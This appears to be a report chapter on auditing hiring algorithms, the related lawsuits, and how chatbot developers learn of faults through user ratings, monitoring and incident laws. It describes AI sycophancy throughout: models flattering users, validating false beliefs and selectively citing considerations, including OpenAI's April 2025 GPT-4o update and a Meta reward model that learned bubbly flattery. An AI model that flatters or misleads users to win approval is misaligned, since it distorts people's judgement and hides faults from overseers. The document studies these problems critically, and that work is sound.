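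Webster aptly calls Grok's result an "illusion of neutrality", but Grok was not rating at random, since it rejected the plain service-industry résumé. It seems to have responded to business vocabulary, which all three of the original résumés contained. Such a chatbot could still be unfair if only some groups of applicants know the right vocabulary, and a test that changes only the names would miss this. The study covered three office jobs and one set of instructions, and the 2025 chatbots it tested are several generations old by late 2026. Webster did the research independently, but when he wrote it up he was working as a contractor for Microsoft, which owns one of the tested services. These limitations do not affect the main point, which rests on logic as much as on data. Equal ratings are evidence of fair judgement only if the tool can tell a suitable applicant from an unsuitable one.

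### Lawsuits over hiring software

Applicants who cannot rely on audits can sue, and a court can compel a company to disclose records that it would not show an outside researcher. *Mobley v. Workday* is the most advanced US case against a vendor of AI hiring tools. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let most of the case continue on the theory of disparate impact (Dorrian 2025, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Under that theory, a practice can be unlawful because it affects groups unequally, so a program's lack of motive is no defence. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue their age claim together.

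Workday has challenged that theory too. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 the company argued that the federal age-discrimination law protects job applicants only from intentional discrimination, as two federal appeals courts had held. In June the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) puts the hearing in March 2027.

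In filings of 10 November 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age group. It said the classes could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. As Bot Mutiny describes the filings, the case concerns three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday said two companies built them using different data.

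If the judge accepts that the applicants' situations are too different to group together, each applicant would have to show what the software did in their own case. Examining cases one at a time can reveal isolated errors, but it is a poor way to find a pattern of bias across many applicants. Workday's claim that employers make the decisions also shows how neither the vendor nor the employer may end up taking responsibility. New York's law requires employers to audit the software, even though vendors can examine it and employers often cannot.

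In 2025 Arshon Harper sued the broadcaster Sirius XM, alleging that its screening software had rejected him for about 150 jobs because of proxies for race. In January 2026 two applicants sued Eightfold AI, a company that scores candidates for large employers. They argued that the scores were consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants should have been able to see them and correct mistakes. This argument did not require them to allege bias. If it succeeds, applicants could find isolated errors in their own files, but they still would not see anyone else's score.

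### What makes repair more likely

These cases are too few, and too famous, to show how often audits lead to repair. Comparing them does suggest what helps.

Publicity helped with face analysis, where the researchers named three competing companies and ranked them on a measure that none of them could easily reject. Northpointe received at least as much publicity but changed little, because it could defend a different measure. The trade-offs each remedy required probably mattered as well. Better photographs and training improved face analysis for darker-skinned women without making it worse for anyone else, and Optum's developers could predict health instead of cost. Northpointe could have equalised false alarm rates between Black and white defendants only by giving up something else, such as scores that meant the same thing for both groups.

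Auditors' recommendations depend on the data they can access. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the faulty target because they had the scores, the inputs and the patients' later health. An auditor who has only a table of selection rates can report that one group's rate is 0.7 times another's, but cannot tell whether the training data, the target or the employer's own cut-off caused the difference.

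A legal duty to audit seems weak unless someone also has a duty to act on the result. New York's law requires employers to audit their tools and publish the results, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to avoid both. The federal threat has diminished since April 2025, when President Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. The EEOC has moved to close its pending complaints of that kind, although applicants can still sue. In healthcare, a 2024 federal rule went further than New York's law by requiring providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts by May 2025 to find and reduce discrimination by tools that guide patient care.

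Of these factors, only an independent re-test can show whether a repair worked. Without it, outsiders would have had IBM's figure of 3.5% and no reason to suspect the 17% that the re-test found. A company that expects a second public test also has more reason to make the repair.

### Whether managers' beliefs affect the response

Chao and Choi, whose experiments found that people accept bad news more readily from an AI, have suggested that companies may audit AI too little. This is conjecture, because their participants judged decisions about themselves and the researchers collected no data on how many audits companies commission or why. A manager who hears few complaints about a program might plausibly see less need to test it. But a manager who expects bad publicity or a lawsuit might test a program more carefully than a human team. New York also requires bias audits of some software but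 not of recruiters.

None of the audits described here recorded whether the managers who received them thought the software was neutral. The documented motives for managers' responses are mostly legal and commercial. Lawyers may advise an employer to hide a low ratio because they think the tool could be biased, so silence after an audit can come from suspicion of the tool as well as trust in it. The closest experimental evidence suggests that belief in neutrality has no large effect. In Bigman and colleagues' study, Norwegian technology workers were about as likely to want an internal audit when a program had discriminated as when a person had.

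A researcher could test the idea by giving managers the same audit result, telling some that it concerned a program and others that it concerned a team of recruiters, and asking them to divide a fixed budget between further investigation, repair and other needs. If the researcher first asked the managers how impartial and how accurate they thought the program and the recruiters were, the results would show which belief, if either, was associated with spending less on investigation and repair.

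Doubting a system does not seem to be enough to get it fixed either. Webster cites a Harvard Business School study in which 88% of executives and senior human-resources leaders believed that their screening software was unintentionally filtering out qualified candidates. Their companies were still using it, though the leaders' doubts were about its accuracy rather than its neutrality.

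## User feedback and incident reports on AI models after release

An auditor of hiring software knows what to compare because the software has one job, but a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about tax, grief, elections and broken code. Its developer can't test every kind of answer before release, so it learns of many faults only after people start using the model.

Some of those faults are hard for a user to see. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or endorse what they have done. A chatbot may give a woman a thoughtful answer that supports her decision to stop speaking to her sister, then give the sister an equally thoughtful answer that takes the sister's side. Each answer looks fair, and the error shows only when someone compares the two. The error systematically favours the person asking, who therefore has little reason to complain.

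### Who has to suspect a fault

Developers and regulators learn of faults through several feedback channels, and most of these work only if a particular person suspects something.

| Channel | What it carries | Who has to suspect a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Thumbs up or down on an answer | The user |
| Preference comparisons | A choice between two answers | Nobody, but the user must prefer the better answer |
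| Support tickets | A complaint in the user's own words | The user |
| Usage analysis | Patterns across many conversations | The developer, who decides what to look for |
| Outside researchers' reports | Test results that others can repeat | The researcher |
| Public incident databases | Mostly news stories about harm | A victim or journalist |
| Legally required reports | Serious incidents, sent to a regulator | The developer |

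Users rarely press the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the exchanges, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations received any rating. The researchers suggest that the developers weren't motivated to interrupt their work, an explanation that does not involve beliefs about neutrality.

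A company can also look for feedback in what users type next, such as "this doesn't work". Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the mood of each follow-up message and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of exchanges, nearly all of it negative. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of the messages the researchers checked. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that such feedback helps researchers understand users but is noisy training data. Both forms of feedback measure satisfaction, and a user can be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong.

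The buttons also limit what a user can report. For example, a user can't explain with a thumbs-down that the chatbot gave two sisters opposite verdicts. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes ratings and short replies as sparse and skewed towards simple acceptance or rejection. *Constraining Participation* (2024) criticises the feedback features of chatbots for limiting the public's role in shaping the chatbots.

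### How a rating becomes a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained a model on the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week or two later. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

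The researchers first built a reward model, a program that scores answers. They trained it on a million examples, each containing a conversation, the chatbot's answer and a record of whether the user had left a heart. They raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% so that the program had enough of them to learn from. An answer without a heart counted as a zero, so even users who did nothing influenced the scores.

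The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the one most likely to earn a heart, and the researchers trained the chatbot to write more answers like it. They also trained it for helpfulness and safety, using separate reward models and prompts.

Picking the best of four drafts can greatly magnify a small preference. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its drafts, and the reward model always ranks a flattering draft first. The chance that at least one of four drafts flatters is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, so the answers chosen for training would flatter nearly three times as often as the chatbot's drafts do. Training for other goals and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model would limit the effect.

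In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and its tone became noticeably more bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, a model could learn to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals of harmful requests, since people seldom send a heart in response to a refusal.

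Preference comparisons produce a similar score in a different way. In the commonly used Bradley–Terry model, if two answers have scores *a* and *b*, a person prefers the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). If 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the best-fitting score for the flattering answer is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whatever their reasons for preferring it.

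### The argument from neutrality, premise by premise

The case that perceived neutrality weakens this kind of correction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers depend on users' reports to correct some faults in released models.
2. Users report only the faults they notice.
3. Users who think a model neutral are less likely to notice that its answers are slanted.
4. Slanted answers therefore persist, and training on users' ratings may make them more common.

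Users who file support tickets have almost always noticed a problem, but this is less often true of users who rate answers. A conservative may press thumbs-down on a left-leaning answer because it is irritating, without thinking about bias. Users also mark down answers that are right. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving a machine-learning problem, one participant had a mistaken theory about what was wrong with a model. The less sycophantic of two chatbots corrected the theory, but the participant ignored the correction and later rated that chatbot's reliability as low.

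In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf or taking over personal decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

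The researchers then looked separately at conversations in which harm seemed to have occurred. Approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. It was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a former partner a message it had drafted. This fits the premise, because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people who believe a falsehood do not. But the difference is partly a product of the method, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one sign of the second kind of case. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

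### Whether users notice slant

People can recognise political slant when someone asks them to look for it. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as leaning left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Many people therefore don't think of chatbots as politically neutral, at least once a researcher has raised the subject.

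Whether people notice a chatbot's slant seems to depend heavily on whether it favours their own view. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss divisive political issues with chatbots. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that the first of three experiments had 1,083 participants, most of whom talked about gun control. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to affirm the participant's view and another to question it. People tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.

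These participants seem to have judged a chatbot's neutrality by how closely it matched their own opinions. If they had assumed that a machine must be impartial, they would have considered the disagreeable chatbot impartial too. A developer who counted complaints of bias would hear about the chatbot that challenged people but not the one that agreed with them. The developer could then reduce complaints by making the model agree with everyone.

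Users also miss sycophancy outside politics. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those with the endorsing chatbot became more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), about 7% of participants mentioned objectivity or fairness in their written impressions of the endorsing chatbot, compared with 8% for the critical one, which was not a significant difference. These figures show that endorsing users' behaviour did not damage the chatbot's reputation for objectivity, but they don't show that most users believed it was objective, because most did not raise the subject.

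The wording of the answers may help hide the flattery. Stanford (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The answer never told the user they were right, and it sounded more like a report than a compliment.

Users may not notice a chatbot's sycophancy even when they can compare it directly with another chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 participants used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and most did not notice the difference. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations.

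Selective answers are even harder to detect because every statement in them can be true. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot with no special instructions was more likely to raise a consideration if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. For example, it might mention the higher salary to someone inclined to take a new job and the longer commute to someone inclined to turn it down. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Those who saw random examples of the rule found it nearly five times as often as those who worked with an ordinary chatbot, which tended to supply examples that fitted their existing guess. The chatbot's users also became more confident, which gave them less reason to report a problem.

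A biased AI model can influence people who don't notice its bias. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2025) had people write about social issues with an AI assistant that suggested biased phrases. Participants' opinions shifted towards the positions the assistant was biased towards, and most were unaware of the bias. Warning them about it, before or after the task, did not prevent the shift. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, found that biased chatbots shifted people's opinions even away from their own party's position.

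Some users notice faults without help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who decided that ChatGPT's feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position. Others recognised the flattery and liked it, including some who found it a comfort when they were struggling, which shows that a person may notice a fault and still not want the developer to fix it. The study draws on what users chose to write, so it cannot show how common either reaction is.

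### Whether a belief in neutrality is what blinds them

These results establish that users often miss a slant in their favour, but the argument also depends on them missing it because they think the model is neutral. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) offers some support. It cites research finding that people resist opposing views less when they come from chatbots, because they see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them. Intent to persuade is a motive, so this comes close to measuring perceived neutrality, but the research concerns how readily people change their minds, not whether they detect or report a slant.

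Cheng and colleagues tested the idea more directly in an experiment where 801 people imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, and asked how objective the adviser was. Replies that took the participants' side made them surer that they were right and less inclined to make amends, and this effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser more objective.

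This is the best evidence for the argument, but two things weaken it. Participants judged the adviser after reading its reply, and people who enjoy being told they are right may call the adviser objective for that reason. The AI label also made no significant difference to how far flattery swayed people. If a general belief that machines are neutral were responsible, the same words should have had more influence when they seemed to come from a machine.

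### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of users rating a fault favourably is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025 and later withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

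The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change's contribution.

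The company had several chances to catch the fault before release:

- **Automated tests** of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small share of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

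Some testers had partly noticed the error and reported it to colleagues who could have stopped the release, but OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive ratings and released the update.

Within days of the release, users posted examples of the model's absurd praise on social media, and on 27 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". That night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

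Users thus helped hide the fault through their ratings and exposed it through the screenshots they shared. A person rating one answer saw only praise for their own idea, while people scrolling through other users' screenshots could see the model praising everybody's ideas, including terrible ones. Sub-postmasters likewise found it easier to blame Horizon once they had read one another's stories. The flattery after the GPT-4o update was also unusually obvious, and milder flattery might have produced no screenshots worth sharing.

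### Belief in neutrality or pleasure in agreement

A simpler explanation for GPT-4o's ratings is that people like to hear that they are right, whoever tells them, so the ratings do not show that users thought it impartial. In the experiment with labelled replies, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies higher in quality and trusted their source more, whether they thought a person or an AI had written them. They also rated replies more highly when they believed a person was the author. If flattery appealed to people because they thought machines were neutral, the AI label should have raised the ratings.

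Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar preference in everyday tasks. They tested how well four versions of one model, each with different instructions, kept to correct answers when a user argued against them. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

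However, the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the model without special instructions. Users seem to have penalised candour more than they rewarded extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a balanced chatbot about as much as one that reinforced their opinions (averages of 5.49 and 5.17), and trusted both more than one that opposed them (4.56). Developers may therefore be able to keep users' approval without flattering them.

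People could find agreement more appealing when it comes from a source they believe is neutral. Most people discount praise from a friend, who has a reason to be kind, and might value the same praise more from a source that seems to have no such reason. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence of this in how people judged their own behaviour, but no significant effect on how they rated the replies, and developers train models on such ratings.

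An experiment could test whether users rate flattering answers highly because they enjoy agreement or because they believe the chatbot is neutral. All users would see the same answers, but some would be told that the company earns more when they come back, and others that it has nothing to gain. If both groups rated the flattering answers equally highly, pleasure in agreement would be enough to explain the ratings. If the first group rated them lower or reported them more often, belief in the chatbot's neutrality would have been making users less likely to object to flattery.

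### Channels that do not rely on users' beliefs

The first premise, that developers depend on users' reports, is the easiest to dispute, because developers and researchers can look for slant themselves, whether or not users think the machine is neutral.

Before a model is released, testers can describe the same quarrel to it from each side and count how often it supports whoever is asking, which a single user cannot do. Naveed and Fain included such a test. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which members of an online forum had asked whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had decided that they were. On average, the models sided with the person in 51% of these cases. Such tests miss problems that nobody has thought to test for. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, but warned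 that its tests would not catch everything.

**Automated monitoring** covers conversations that nobody rated. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, and a larger model graded the rest. The larger model found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,100. In a validation test, the first step wrongly discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Privacy rules also confined the researchers to single conversations, so they could see what users did afterwards only if the users returned to the same conversation and described it.

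A monitoring model may also share the faults of the model it monitors and so miss the same errors. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred answers more likely to distort a user's judgement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users contribute information that models cannot find by themselves. For instance, when a user describes a dispute with a sister, only the user knows whether she has already apologised.

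Outcome statistics reveal errors in lending because lenders record defaults, but nobody records whether a chatbot's advice ended a friendship. The figures companies do have, such as how often people return, can be misleading. In the experiment on real quarrels, people were 13% more willing to use the flattering chatbot again, which a company that judged advice by return visits would count as success.

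Outside researchers can compare a model's answers without complaints or the company's permission, and they showed that many companies' models were sycophantic. But they usually can't see real conversations or the training data, and the developer may replace the model before they publish. The company's terms of service may also forbid the kind of testing that reveals a fault.

### Proposals for reporting flaws from outside

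Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security holes, and some researchers want the same for AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report form that would identify the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. The paper also calls on developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws and to promise not to sue or ban people who investigate in good faith. It also proposes a shared centre to pass reports on, since a flaw in one company's model often exists in others.

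In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. Anyone could check this with one prompt. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

A slant is harder to report in this way because a single flattering answer proves little. A useful report would need hundreds of paired questions and a count of the results, and the company would need staff who can assess statistics as well as reproduce a glitch. Programmes that pay for reports have mostly rewarded those about security holes and ways around safeguards. Unless they broaden their scope, a researcher who found that a chatbot gave women more cautious career advice than men might have nowhere to send the evidence except a journal or a newspaper.

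### What developers must report in California and the EU

Reporting laws for AI models deal mainly with disasters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

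The law's definition covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also submit reports, but only about these kinds of incident. The definition would not cover the flattering GPT-4o update or a chatbot that consistently gave one group worse advice about loans.

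The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more widely, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and major disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also covers breaches of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm.

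Under a second EU duty, companies that supply high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The EU has postponed its rules for these systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Both laws set deadlines that depend on when the company learns of the incident. If a lender's software supplier has never compared refusal rates between men and women, it has no incident to report, however many women its program has wrongly refused. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will also require suppliers to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use, which could reveal such a skew even if nobody complains. But that requirement takes effect on the same postponed dates.
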